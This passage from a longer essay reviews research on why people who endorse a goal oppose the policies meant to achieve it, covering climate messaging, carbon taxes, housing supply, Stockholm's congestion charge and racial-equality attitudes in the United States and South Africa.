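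*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Campbell co-wrote, is the largest direct comparison of climate messages. It tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Because it was a registered report, the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so a disappointing result couldn't have kept the study from being published.

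Six of the ten messages significantly changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, a message about the scientific consensus had the largest effect on belief in climate change, about 3 points, or roughly a seventh of the gap between the parties. The original researchers could improve their messages beforehand, so outdated or clumsy wording is a less convincing explanation for the small effects.

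If people doubt climate change because the usual remedies offend their values, a message tailored to Republican values should work better on Republicans than on Democrats. But Voelkel and colleagues found that the persuasiveness of messages varied little by party. According to Giglietto's summary, only 12 of 90 tests for a party difference were significant, and chance alone would produce four or five at the usual 5% threshold. This counts against the broad idea that each party needs its own message, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that people doubt a problem more when they read about a remedy they dislike.

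None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes, and the consensus message that raised belief the most reduced them by about 4 points. So even the small changes in attitude may not lead to actions that require sacrifice, a mismatch discussed in a later section.

Other evidence better supports solution aversion. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) took issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ and paired them with remedies that appealed to one side. Across four experiments, the two sides then disagreed about how important the issues were. People played down a problem when they disliked the remedy and exaggerated it when they liked the remedy. The researchers call the second effect *solution attraction*.

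Starting with neutral issues rules out one explanation of the original climate result, that Republicans were repeating a position they already associated with their party. But Kafka and colleagues measured how much concern and priority people thought an issue deserved, and people can change their priorities without changing their view of the facts. They also found that zero-sum thinking, the belief that one party's gains must be the other's losses, played a role, so some people may have been reacting less to the remedy itself than to which side would win. Two of the three researchers also wrote the 2014 paper, so their work is not an independent confirmation.

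The evidence for system justification theory, a related theory, is also mixed. It holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair and good, so they may deny environmental problems that seem to call those arrangements into question. If so, presenting environmental protection as a way to preserve the existing system should help. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found limited and mixed support for this approach. In the megastudy, however, a message about preserving the system produced the largest rise in people's intentions to act politically, at 3.7 points.

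Some researchers have drawn practical advice from work on solution aversion. The political scientist Megan Mullin suggested to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that debating policy before science might help. This would make sense if opposition to policies keeps people from accepting the science, but the megastudy found only small party differences, which is a reason not to expect too much.

### Adapting to climate change or slowing it

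Governments can respond to climate change by reducing emissions (mitigation) or by preparing for its effects (adaptation). Adaptation fits more easily with conservative values such as self-reliance and security. If solution aversion drives Republican doubts about climate change, Republicans should be more receptive to adaptation than to mitigation.

Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, registered this prediction in advance and tested it on 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Everyone answered questions about adaptation and then similar questions about mitigation. The adaptation questions mentioned only extreme weather for a randomly chosen group, and attributed that weather to human-caused climate change for the rest.

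| Average answer | Adaptation, weather only | Adaptation, climate change named | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the problem and the need to act (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.34 | 4.2 |
| Support for policies (1–7) | 4.59 | 4.23 | 4.2 |
| Likelihood of acting oneself (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.67 | 3.0 |

As predicted, Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation, by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scales when the questions mentioned only weather. The difference shrank to about 0.1 when the questions named climate change, and for policies it was no longer statistically significant. Contrary to the prediction, Republicans said they were more likely to take personal steps towards mitigation than adaptation. This may be because the mitigation steps included buying efficient light bulbs, while the adaptation steps included buying sandbags or extra insurance.

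The belief scores are weak evidence for solution aversion because the questions were about different claims. Someone can think extreme weather is getting worse and doubt that humans are changing the climate without contradicting themselves. Campbell and Kay ran a better test by keeping the scientific claim the same and changing only the remedy.

Bayes and colleagues matched the two sets of policies so that each included more regulation, a cost to businesses, a tax credit and public money for research. A general dislike of government intervention therefore can't easily explain why the adaptation policies got more support. Naming climate change reduced support for identical adaptation policies by 0.36 points.

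In Campbell and Kay's account, dislike of the remedy creates doubt about the problem. Here the name of the problem reduced support for the remedy. The drop was about 0.5 points among strong Republicans and 0.1 among weaker ones, which suggests that "climate change" works partly as a sign of which party a policy belongs to. (The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.)

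Leaving climate change out of the adaptation questions did not make people more willing to accept it afterwards. Average belief on the mitigation questions was 4.22 in the group that had read only about weather and 4.23 in the group that had read about climate change. A politician who promotes flood defences without mentioning climate change may win some Republican support for them, but this experiment gives no reason to expect those supporters to become less sceptical of climate change.

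## Doubt that the means will work

Some people accept that a problem exists but doubt that the proposed remedy will work, unlike the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiments, who doubted a problem when they disliked its remedy. For example, someone who wants lower emissions but thinks drivers will keep driving whatever petrol costs has little reason to support a fuel tax. They would expect it to take their money without reducing emissions.

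In the first section's model, doubt that the means will work lowers Δp, their perceived effectiveness, but doesn't change V, the value of the outcome. By that section's test, a voter who underestimates what a tax would achieve is mistaken rather than incoherent.

Researchers can distinguish mistaken voters from incoherent ones by giving them evidence that the tax works, which a poll can't do. The evidence should win over mistaken voters, but it gives incoherent voters no new reason to change their minds because they already believe the tax works.

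Doubt about a policy can also be correct. A carbon tax in one country may cut fuel use as economists predict and still make almost no difference to the climate.

### Three beliefs that predict support

The 20-country survey, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, is the broadest evidence on how such beliefs relate to support. Respondents answered detailed questions about a carbon tax with cash transfers, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a green infrastructure programme.

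Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in support each of the three beliefs from the first section explained. Beliefs that the policies would reduce emissions and pollution explained 24%, the belief that one's own household would lose explained 15%, and the belief that low earners would lose explained 8%. Worry about the consequences of climate change explained only 4%. These are correlations, so they don't show that the beliefs caused the support.

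Most respondents thought all three policies would reduce emissions, but they were less sure that people would change their behaviour. In France and Germany, only about 40% thought a carbon tax would encourage people to drive less, compared with more than 55% in Japan, Poland, South Korea and Spain. Someone who agrees that a tax would reduce emissions may also expect only a tiny reduction. The model depends on the size of the effect, which a question with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" doesn't measure.

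People were much more pessimistic about who would gain. In the high-income countries, about a fifth thought low earners would gain from the carbon tax, and a similar share thought their own household would. Equal cash transfers make such a tax progressive, because poorer households buy less fuel and so, on average, get back more than they pay.

Some respondents watched a five-minute video, to test whether explaining the policies would change people's minds. It described how each policy works, including its drawbacks, and gave the amount the carbon tax would add to the price of petrol and the cash each adult would receive. Support for the carbon tax rose significantly in every country except Mexico. In the other countries, support was on average 27% higher among people who saw the video than among those who didn't, ranging from 11% higher in China to 55% higher in Germany. The video had less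 effect on support for the car ban and least on support for green infrastructure, which was already popular.

The share who believed that low-income people would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30% to 47%. The video about the damage from climate change, described in the first section, made people more worried but didn't change these beliefs and hardly affected support for the policies. The model predicts this contrast when people already value the outcome but doubt the means.

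However, the policy video changed several beliefs at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra support came from greater confidence that the tax would work. Some viewers may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If many had done so, support should have risen for climate policies the video didn't mention, but support for compulsory building insulation did not rise significantly.

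### People who would gain but expect to lose

French opposition to carbon taxes shows how badly people can misjudge what a policy will cost them. The Yellow Vests movement began in late 2018 with protests against rising fuel prices, and the government froze its carbon tax in response. A few months later, Douenne and Fabre asked 3,002 French people about a further tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide for *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020). The tax would add about €0.11 to the price of a litre of petrol, and the government would return the revenue as a yearly dividend of €110 per adult. Only 10% approved, and 70% disapproved.

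Using official data on household spending, the researchers estimated that 70% of households would gain financially, but only 14% of respondents expected to gain. Adjusted for household size, the average household would gain €24 a year, while the average respondent expected to lose €89. Even assuming that nobody would cut back on fuel, 77% of respondents were too pessimistic.

This mistake concerns C, the expected burden, rather than Δp. For a household that gains, C is negative, so a person with no other objection should support the policy even if they think it won't help the climate. Most people who would gain didn't know it, so their opposition isn't evidence of incoherence.

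Respondents also doubted that the policy would work. Only 17% said it would be effective in reducing pollution and fighting climate change, and 66% said it wouldn't. On average, they predicted motorists' response to higher fuel prices about right and overestimated the response of households heating their homes. These estimates don't support an obvious explanation for their doubt, that they expected people to buy the same amount of fuel at any price.

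A better explanation may be that the policy seemed too small. Douenne and Fabre calculated that it would cut French emissions by 0.8% and global emissions by 0.01%. A respondent who thought this would hardly help fight climate change was not mistaken, though the tax could still be worthwhile as one of many policies.

The researchers then tried to correct people's beliefs about their own finances. They used each respondent's heating, home and car use to predict whether the household would gain or lose, and said that such predictions were right in five cases out of six. Only 12% of the people who had expected to lose accepted a prediction that they would gain, while 82% of those who had expected to gain accepted a prediction that they would lose. The second group was small, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval (65% to 91%) is far above 12%.

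Rejecting the good news can be reasonable. A person who is 90% sure they will lose, and then hears a contrary prediction from a source that is right five times out of six, should still be about 64% sure they will lose. But this can explain the difference between the groups only if the pessimists started out much more confident than the optimists, and they had no good reason to be. For some households the predicted gain or loss was so large that the prediction was almost certainly right, and these respondents resisted good news just as much.

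Information about the policy's other effects did little better. When people were told that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution, the share who thought the policy effective rose by about 5 percentage points. Explaining that the policy would help the poorest households didn't change the average belief.

Germans were more willing to accept good news about a carbon price they were already paying. Behringer, Endres and Korsinnek (2025), in *Cost perceptions and the support for carbon pricing*, surveyed people in January and February 2024, just after the price rose to €45 per tonne. They asked some respondents what this price cost their household, and others what a future price of €200 would cost. They then told a random half of each group the actual figure, calculated from the household's energy use.

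About 64% had overestimated the current cost, and learning the real figure made people 4.5 points more likely to find carbon pricing acceptable. The effect was particularly strong among people who had opposed the policy. But 72% had underestimated the future cost, and learning what it would be made people 9.6 points more likely to reject carbon pricing. Correcting people's mistakes about a policy can therefore raise or lower support for it, depending on which way they were mistaken.

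### More homes and lower prices

Housing is a clearer case of doubt about the remedy itself. Most economists think building more homes in a region lowers prices and rents there, or at least slows their rise. If the public disagrees, a renter can want cheaper housing and oppose new homes without contradiction. The new building would bring noise and construction traffic, and in the renter's view it wouldn't lower anyone's rent.

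Clayton Nall, Christopher Elmendorf and Stan Oklobdzija surveyed people in American cities and suburbs for *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (2022). Nearly all renters and a majority of homeowners said they wanted lower prices and rents in their city. But only about 30% to 40% of respondents thought a 10% increase in the region's housing supply would lower them. Respondents generally gave correct answers about the effects of supply in other markets, so they weren't simply confused about supply and demand.

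The homeowners' answers are surprising, because lower prices would reduce the value of their own homes. Some may have been thinking of their children, or may have given the answer that sounded generous. In either case, they might no longer say they want lower prices if the question mentioned this loss.

In a later paper, *Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), the same researchers found that people's beliefs about supply were weak and unstable, but that they more consistently blamed developers and landlords for high prices. Large majorities in both parties supported price controls, subsidies for buyers and renters, and restrictions on developers and landlords, and thought these would do more for affordability than allowing more building. So these respondents do support ways to make housing affordable, though not the one most economists recommend.

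The instability makes it harder to say that doubt about supply causes opposition to building. People whose answers change between surveys may never have thought much about the question, and may oppose a new apartment block for other reasons, such as parking. *Do Housing Supply Skeptics Learn?* (2024), an experiment by the same team, suggests that the belief matters anyway. The team tried four ways of explaining housing markets, and several increased both understanding and support for looser building rules, by roughly 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. Support rose as much among homeowners as among renters, which would be odd if homeowners opposed building mainly to protect the value of their homes.

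### Forgetting that other people will adapt

Fuel taxes and new housing both work by changing what many people do. A voter who assumes everyone will behave as before will notice the tax but overlook its benefit. Surveys can't easily show that this error changes votes, because voters have many other reasons to dislike a tax. In a laboratory game, researchers can remove most of those reasons and calculate a policy's effects exactly.

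Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster (2018) ran such an experiment in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*. Their subjects voted on whether to play a prisoner's dilemma or a version of it that taxed both choices, with a heavier tax on defecting. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs below have the structure of these games, with a tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on defecting.

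| Your choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no tax | 9 | 3 |
| Defect, no tax | 11 | 5 |
| Cooperate, with tax | 8 | 2 |
| Defect, with tax | 7 | 1 |

Without the tax, defecting pays more whatever the other player does (11 against 9, or 5 against 3). Two players who each want as much money as possible will therefore defect and earn 5 each. With the tax, cooperating always pays more (8 against 7, or 2 against 1), so the same two players will cooperate and earn 8 each. The tax leaves each player 3 better off, even though it lowers every payoff in the table.

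How someone should vote depends on what they expect the other player to do. Suppose a voter thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p in the untaxed game and q in the taxed one. The voter's best choice in the untaxed game is to defect, which earns 11p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 6p. The best choice in the taxed game is to cooperate, which earns 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q. The taxed game is better only if q − p is greater than 0.5, which means the voter must expect the tax to raise the rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points.

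A voter who expects the tax to raise cooperation from 20% to 60% would vote against it, because they expect to earn 5.6 with the tax and 6.2 without it. If cooperation actually rose to 90%, they would earn 7.4 with the tax. They want more money and understand the table, but they underestimate how much other people will respond to the tax.

In the experiment, a majority voted against the tax that would have helped them. Subjects also supported changes that raised every payoff but turned a game with easy cooperation into a dilemma, which left them worse off. Dal Bó and colleagues measured what subjects expected others to do, and found that subjects systematically underestimated how much changing the game would change behaviour. They also showed that these mistaken beliefs had a causal effect on the vote.

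This experiment is strong evidence that people can vote against their own goals because they misjudge a policy's effects. The goal was money, everyone knew the payoffs, and nobody had to trust a government to spend the revenue well. But these conditions make it unlike most votes. In a real referendum, campaigners and experts also tell voters how others will respond, though voters may not believe them.

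### What changed when Stockholm tried a congestion charge

Trying a policy lets people see how others respond. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Drivers who had expected to pay and still sit in the same traffic jams could see that other people had stopped driving.

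Support rose as well, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges: an overview* (2014) by Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on the scheme. About 36% supported the charge in autumn 2005, before the trial, and about half did during it. In a referendum in September 2006, about 53% of the city's voters backed the charge. The city brought it back permanently in 2007, and within a few years support was around 70%.

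One explanation is that people learned the charge worked. In a study of attitudes before and after the trial, Geertje Schuitema, Linda Steg and Sonja Forward (2010) found that people thought the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more, and raised their travel costs less, than they had expected. So the trial seems to have raised Δp and lowered C, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Behringer and colleagues cite a similar case in Switzerland, where acceptance of a tax on rubbish rose after people's early concerns about its fairness and effectiveness proved mistaken.

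Status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement is already in place, could produce the same rise in support even if nobody learned anything about the charge's effects. The charge was a change before 2006, but within a few years it had become the existing arrangement that people would prefer to keep. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton favoured this explanation for Gothenburg, which introduced its own charge in 2013. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016) found that support rose there too, but that changes in people's beliefs about the charge's effects couldn't account for the rise.

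The timing of the Stockholm referendum suggests that status quo bias doesn't fully explain the result. The city had switched the charge off at the end of July, so free driving was the status quo again by September, and a slim majority still voted to bring the charge back. But after only seven weeks without the charge, some voters may still have thought of it as normal.

Neither city had a comparison group, so other changes, such as friendlier press coverage, could have contributed to the rise. People who came to accept the charge for other reasons may also have begun to judge its effects more favorably, in which case the new beliefs would be a result of the support rather than its cause.

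### Cause or excuse?

Doubts about a policy can be excuses too. A driver who resents paying for petrol may say that a carbon tax doesn't work, because this sounds better than saying they don't want to pay. Or resentment may lead them to sincerely believe it, much as solution aversion leads people to doubt a problem. In all these cases, a survey would find that people who doubt the policy oppose it.

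Paying people for correct answers discourages them from giving answers they know are false as excuses for opposing a policy. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues ran an extra survey of 1,000 Americans that offered payment for correct answers about climate change and the effects of the policies. The payments hardly changed the answers, and the link between beliefs and support stayed about as strong. This suggests that most respondents weren't saying things they knew to be false. It doesn't rule out sincere wishful thinking, because people who have talked themselves into a belief would think it was the correct answer.

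To test whether a belief causes support, researchers have to change the belief at random and see whether support changes. Douenne and Fabre did this for beliefs about personal gain by offering versions of the dividend limited to people below an income threshold. Someone at the 35th percentile of income was equally likely to see a version for the poorest 40%, which would pay them, or one for the poorest 30%, which wouldn't. From comparisons like this, they estimated that believing the policy would benefit them made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept it. But a person shut out of the dividend might also find the policy unfair, in which case S accounts for some of the effect.

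They used the message about the scientific consensus in the same way, and estimated that believing the policy would reduce emissions raised acceptance by about 40 percentage points. Because the message persuaded only about 5% of people, showing it to everyone would raise acceptance by about 2 points (40% of 5). The working paper also estimates that approval could reach 90% if all the mistaken beliefs were corrected. But this assumes that believing the information would affect the many people who ignored it as much as it affected the few it persuaded. Those who ignored it may have done so because they disliked the tax for other reasons.

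So doubt causes at least some of the opposition. Opposition may also cause doubt, because people who already disapproved of the French policy were less likely to accept good news about it. Among people who had expected the wrong result, education made those who approved of the tax more willing to accept a correction, but had little effect on those who disapproved. The working paper argues that this is evidence of motivated reasoning, because educated people are better at finding arguments for what they want to believe. The abstract of the published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), more cautiously describes the resistance as "consistent with distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning".

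Distrust of government is a serious alternative explanation for why people oppose the means. The French gain depended on a dividend that the government might never pay, and the survey followed soon after mass protests against its fuel taxes. Clerici and colleagues point out that people who distrust an institution may share its goals but oppose its policies because they doubt it can carry them out. In their Italian experiment, people preferred climate policies proposed by the European Union to those proposed by Italy's national or regional governments.

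The German experiment fits this explanation because its good news about current costs didn't depend on a promise. Respondents were already paying the carbon price and only had to believe a calculation about their own energy use. The calculation persuaded opponents of carbon pricing most, which suggests that disliking a policy isn't enough to make people reject good news about it. But the two surveys differ in many other ways, including the country and the size of the mistakes.

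Countries that already pay a dividend provide a better test. Canada and Switzerland were both returning carbon revenue to residents when Mildenberger and colleagues (2022, summarised by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues) surveyed people there. Residents of both countries underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount barely changed support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Distrust of a promised payment can't easily explain this, since the governments were already paying. Mildenberger and colleagues concluded that people's attitudes to the tax depended mostly on which party they identified with.

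## Racial equality: support for the principle, opposition to the policies

For decades, most white Americans have told pollsters that they support racial equality while opposing many of the policies designed to bring it about. This principle-implementation gap has been studied for longer than any other gap between ends and means, and scholars still disagree about whether the stated support for equality is sincere. In research on carbon taxes and housing, by contrast, scholars mostly accept that people want the outcome and try to explain why they reject the means.

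### Integration in principle and in practice

Smith and Sheatsley found that white Americans' support for integrated public transport and equal job opportunities in NORC surveys rose from under 45% in the early 1940s to well over 70% by 1970. NORC then dropped these questions because so many people agreed that the answers no longer showed useful differences between respondents.

Attitudes to policy did not change in the same way. Krysan and Moberg (2016), in *A Portrait of African American and White Racial Attitudes*, warn that the change since the 1940s is much more complicated than people generally assume. The figures below, all for white Americans, come from *Racial Attitudes in America* (1997) by Howard Schuman and colleagues. Busing means sending children to schools in other districts so that black and white children learn together.

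| View | Earlier support | Later support |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white children should go to the same schools | 32% (1942) | 96% (1995) |
| Black people should have as good a chance as white people at any job | 45% (1944) | 97% (1972) |
| The federal government should see that black people get fair treatment in jobs | 38% (1964) | 28% (1996) |
| Favour busing | 13% (1972) | 33% (1996) |

People can oppose busing for reasons unrelated to race, such as a long ride to school, and only about half of black Americans favoured it in the early 1970s. The third row is more puzzling, because the question mentioned only fair treatment, not quotas or preferences. Some people who didn't support federal action didn't oppose it either, since the question let them say the issue didn't interest them.

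Support for enforcement did grow in the case of hotels and restaurants. In 1964, less than half of white Americans wanted the federal government to guarantee black people access to them, but about two-thirds did by 1974. By then the Civil Rights Act had required this access for ten years, so people may have got used to it, as Stockholm's drivers did with the congestion charge.

### Do people mean it?

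In the first section's model, the simplest explanation is that people value racial equality (V) less than their answers suggest. They may be hiding their real view because it would sound racist, or they may sincerely like equality but not enough to give anything up for it.

In *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (1997), James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens tested for racial views that people hide in surveys. They read some white respondents a list of three things and asked how many made them angry, but not which ones. Other white respondents heard the same list with a fourth item, a black family moving in next door. Among white Southerners, the average count was 0.42 higher for the longer list, which implies that about 42% were angry about the black family. The share was much lower in the rest of the country. Some white Southerners therefore probably overstated their support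 for integration to be polite, but opposition to busing and affirmative action was common across the country.

Mary Jackman raised the other possibility in 1978. She found that educated white people were more likely than less educated ones to endorse integration in principle, but hardly more likely to support government action to achieve it. She suspected that education had taught them the right answer without deepening their commitment. Geoffrey Wodtke later found, in surveys from 1972 to 2010, that white people who scored high on a short vocabulary test also expressed less prejudice and more support for integration than low scorers, but were generally no more likely to support laws against housing discrimination or government aid for black people.

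Newswire's *Are Smart People Less Racist?*, a press release about Wodtke's study, reports that 71% of the high scorers recognised that black people face job discrimination, but only 12% supported racial preferences and 22% supported busing. At least 59% (71 minus 12) therefore recognised the discrimination without supporting preferences. The press release concludes that these people are "more sophisticated racists", but the figures don't establish this, because someone can know that employers discriminate and still think preferences are the wrong response.

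Weak commitment should also show when people have to act. In *The New Principle-Practice Gap*, Williams and Cox (2020) asked 311 people whether diversity was an important goal for organisations, then had them read about a black man whose employer had initially overlooked him for promotion. Many called diversity important, but few recommended promoting him. Those who valued diversity because of existing inequality were more likely to recommend promoting him than those who thought diversity improved results.

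This suggests that a commitment to diversity as a way to make better decisions poorly predicts what someone will do about unfairness. But most of the participants were Stanford alumni or parents of Stanford students, and they could only answer that diversity was important or that efforts had "gone too far". Someone with mild views might have chosen the first answer without being strongly committed to diversity.

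### Resentment, self-interest or principle

A person can also value equality in general but think that black Americans don't deserve help. Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders called this attitude *racial resentment* in *Divided by Color* (1996). One question on their scale is whether black people should work their way up "without any special favors", as Irish, Italian and Jewish immigrants did. White people who score high on the scale are much more likely to oppose policies that help black people.

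Someone who dislikes special favours for anybody would also agree with that statement, so a scale like this can't by itself show whether opposition to affirmative action comes from hostility to black people or from a belief in self-reliance.

Paul Sniderman and his colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that white opponents of affirmative action mostly object to big government or to choosing people by race, and that prejudice matters mainly among the less educated. This is an objection to the means itself, S in the model. According to a rival group of theories, white people oppose these policies to protect their group's advantages, and talk of principle makes this opposition seem respectable.

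Federico and Sidanius (2002), in *Racism, Ideology, and Affirmative Action Revisited*, tested the two accounts on 206 white adults in Los Angeles County. They asked how important four objections, including unfairness and reverse discrimination, were to each person's view of affirmative action. People who considered these objections important were much more likely to oppose the policy (r = 0.61).

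Conservatives and people who believed in individual effort were more likely to hold the objections, as Sniderman would expect. But so were people who thought black Americans lacked ability or motivation, people who thought black gains came at others' expense, and people who preferred some groups to rank above others. The standardised coefficients for these three attitudes were between 0.20 and 0.27 with conservatism and individualism held constant. The coefficient for conservatism was about the same, and the one for individualism was slightly higher, at around 0.3.

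The results for education were worse for Sniderman's account. Racism strongly predicted principled objections among people with a college degree (unstandardised coefficient 0.63), but among people without one the coefficient was 0.13 and not statistically significant. A second study followed white undergraduates and found that this link grew stronger as they completed more years of college.

The Los Angeles sample included only 88 white people with degrees, though, and the racism scale had only two questions and low reliability. One of the two questions about individualism asked whether members of all groups now have an equal opportunity to succeed, so it measured a factual belief rather than a value.

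Dislike of the policy can also produce the prejudice. In *The Scar of Race* (1993), Sniderman and Thomas Piazza describe an experiment that changed only the order of the questions. The share of white respondents who agreed that most black people were irresponsible was 26% when interviewers asked about black people first and 43% when they brought up affirmative action first. This resembles solution aversion, except that people thought worse of the beneficiaries instead of doubting the problem. So we can't tell from a correlation between prejudice and opposition how much of the opposition the prejudice caused.

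### Equal treatment or equal results

People who endorse equality may have different outcomes in mind. In *The Long Walk to Equality*, Whyte, Tuitt and Bourne (2024) contrast formal equality, under which the law disregards differences such as race, with substantive equality, under which the law takes account of people's unequal circumstances and the results of those circumstances.

Someone who believes only in formal equality would see racial preferences as the opposite of what they want, rather than a means to it. In 1972, 97% of white Americans agreed with a survey question about having "as good a chance" at a job, and a believer in formal equality can consistently agree with that and oppose affirmative action. But this doesn't explain why so few people wanted the government to ensure fair treatment in jobs, even though fair treatment is formal equality. There must be another reason, such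 as distrust of federal power or a belief that employers already treat people fairly.

The second belief is common. According to *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* (2025), most white Americans think black people have equal opportunities in areas like jobs and loans, and they most often attribute inequality to a lack of motivation. A person who thinks discrimination has ended will expect a policy against it to achieve nothing, so Δp is close to zero.

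Americans also greatly underestimate the wealth gap between black and white families. Michael Kraus and colleagues (2019) found that people thought a typical black family had $90 for every $100 held by a white family, when the true figure was about $10. *Testing the efficacy of three informational interventions for reducing misperceptions* (2021) showed that giving people the data could make their estimates more accurate for at least 18 months. The study is a poor test of whether the data would win over opponents of policy, because participants' initial support for the government doing more about economic inequality between black and white Americans already averaged 5.67 on a seven-point scale.

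Misperception can't be the whole explanation anyway. Most of the high scorers in Wodtke's study knew about job discrimination and still didn't support preferences.

### Changing who benefits

Researchers can test some of these explanations by describing the same policy to everyone and changing only who benefits. For example, a researcher could ask white respondents who oppose a government programme for black people whether they would support an identical programme for women.

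| Reason for opposing the programme | Term in the model | What should happen when women benefit instead |
|---|---|---|
| Little real commitment to racial equality | V | Opposition falls among people who care more about women's equality |
| Racial resentment | S | Opposition falls |
| Defence of white people's interests | C | Opposition falls, because many white people would benefit |
| Belief that black people already have equal opportunity | Δp | Opposition falls unless they think the same about women |
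| Objection to government action | S | No change |
| Objection to preferences for any group | S | No change |

A large drop in opposition would therefore count against the last two reasons, but it wouldn't show which of the others explained the opposition, so it wouldn't prove hostility to black people.

Sniderman and colleagues used experiments of this kind to defend conservatives. In one, published as *The New Racism* (1991), they described a worker who had lost a job, varied the worker's race and other details at random, and asked how much help the government should give. Conservatives were no more likely than liberals to apply a double standard against black workers. In another, which Federico and Sidanius summarise, respondents judged a government guarantee of equal opportunity for either women or black people. College-educated conservatives were no more likely than college-educated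 liberals to prefer the guarantee for women. Less educated conservatives and liberals both cared less about equal opportunity for black people than for women.

These results count against the idea that conservatism is mainly a cover for prejudice. But they compare conservatives with liberals, so they don't rule out a double standard that both groups share.

White Americans as a whole do respond to who benefits. *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health* cites national data in which 70% of them supported tax breaks for businesses that locate "in poor and high unemployment areas", but only 43% did when the places were "largely black areas". Opposition to government can't explain the 27-point gap, because both policies are tax breaks. Opposition to racial targeting could explain it, and so could resentment. But the second version also doesn't say that the areas are poor, and someone might see no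 reason to subsidise a prosperous black suburb.

In a later experiment, Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy (2005) asked white New Yorkers about college scholarships and varied the race of the students who would receive them. Among liberals, racial resentment predicted opposition mainly when the students were black, which looks like prejudice. Among conservatives, it predicted opposition whatever the students' race, so for them the racial resentment scale seemed to measure a general dislike of such programmes.

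Joshua Rabinowitz and colleagues (2009) got a different result with *symbolic racism*, a closely related measure. It predicted white people's opposition to a policy when black people benefited but not when women did. If it measured only a general dislike of government help, it should have predicted opposition in both cases. The two studies used different policies and comparison groups, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, though, they make it hard to treat a high score on either scale as proof of prejudice or as mere conservatism.

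### South Africa, where the beneficiaries are the majority

Nearly all this research is about the attitudes of white Americans. In *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality*, Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017) reviewed it and argued that researchers should look at other countries, include disadvantaged groups, and study how ordinary people explain the gap. They also noted that explanations based on prejudice had come to dominate, and questioned how far reducing prejudice would change societies where most people support equality but often oppose the means of achieving it.

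South Africa's government has tried to undo the effects of apartheid on jobs, schools and land. For *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* (2007), John Dixon, Kevin Durrheim and Colin Tredoux had interviewers telephone 1,556 black and 361 white South Africans. The interviewers asked about the principle of equality in each of these areas, and about both compensatory policies, such as skills training, and preferential policies, such as affirmative action.

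Few white or black respondents opposed the principle of racial equality. Among white respondents, opposition to the policies was about 27 percentage points higher on average than opposition to the principle, and preferential policies were less popular than compensatory ones. Among black respondents, the difference was about 6 points and came from the preferential policies.

People defending their own group's interests could explain the contrast between the two groups, because white people stood to lose from the policies and black people stood to gain. But it doesn't explain why some black respondents accepted equality but opposed preferences that would favour their own group. They may have objected on principle, or doubted that the benefits would reach people like them.

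White respondents who had more contact with black people were less opposed to four of the six policies. In *Challenging the Stubborn Core of Opposition to Equality*, Dixon, Durrheim and colleagues found a similar link in a survey of 794 white South Africans. These are correlations, and white people who support the policies may also be more willing to make black friends.

Black respondents who had more contact with white people were more opposed to three of the policies. The effect was small, but it counts against the hope that better personal relations will close the gap. *Let Them Eat Harmony* draws on other studies to argue that when disadvantaged people come to like an advantaged group, they may also underestimate the injustice they suffer and become less willing to challenge it.

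White opposition in South Africa extends to policies that don't mention race. *How Race Matters for Elites' Views on Redistribution* (2025) compared support for Black Economic Empowerment, a programme that promotes black ownership and employment in business, with support for three policies open to everyone. White elites were the least supportive group for all four policies. Free university education, which doesn't mention race, was less popular overall than Black Economic Empowerment, so leaving race out of a policy doesn't guarantee more support.

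### How big is the gap, and who has it?

Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024), in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans’ Diversity Attitudes*, calculated a gap for each respondent in a national survey of 2,521 Americans from early 2014. They built three scales from 0 to 15, each out of five questions:

- The principle scale asked, for instance, how important it is to value racial diversity and to treat everyone equally. The average was 12.06.
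- The policy scale covered affirmative action, economic assistance for African Americans, and enforcement of anti-discrimination law. The average was 5.25.
- The personal scale asked how people would feel if their child married an atheist, a Muslim, a recent immigrant or someone of another race. The average was 5.44.

People's principle scores averaged 6.80 points higher than their policy scores and 6.49 points higher than their personal scores. People with a larger principle-policy gap also tended to have a larger principle-personal gap (r = 0.30).

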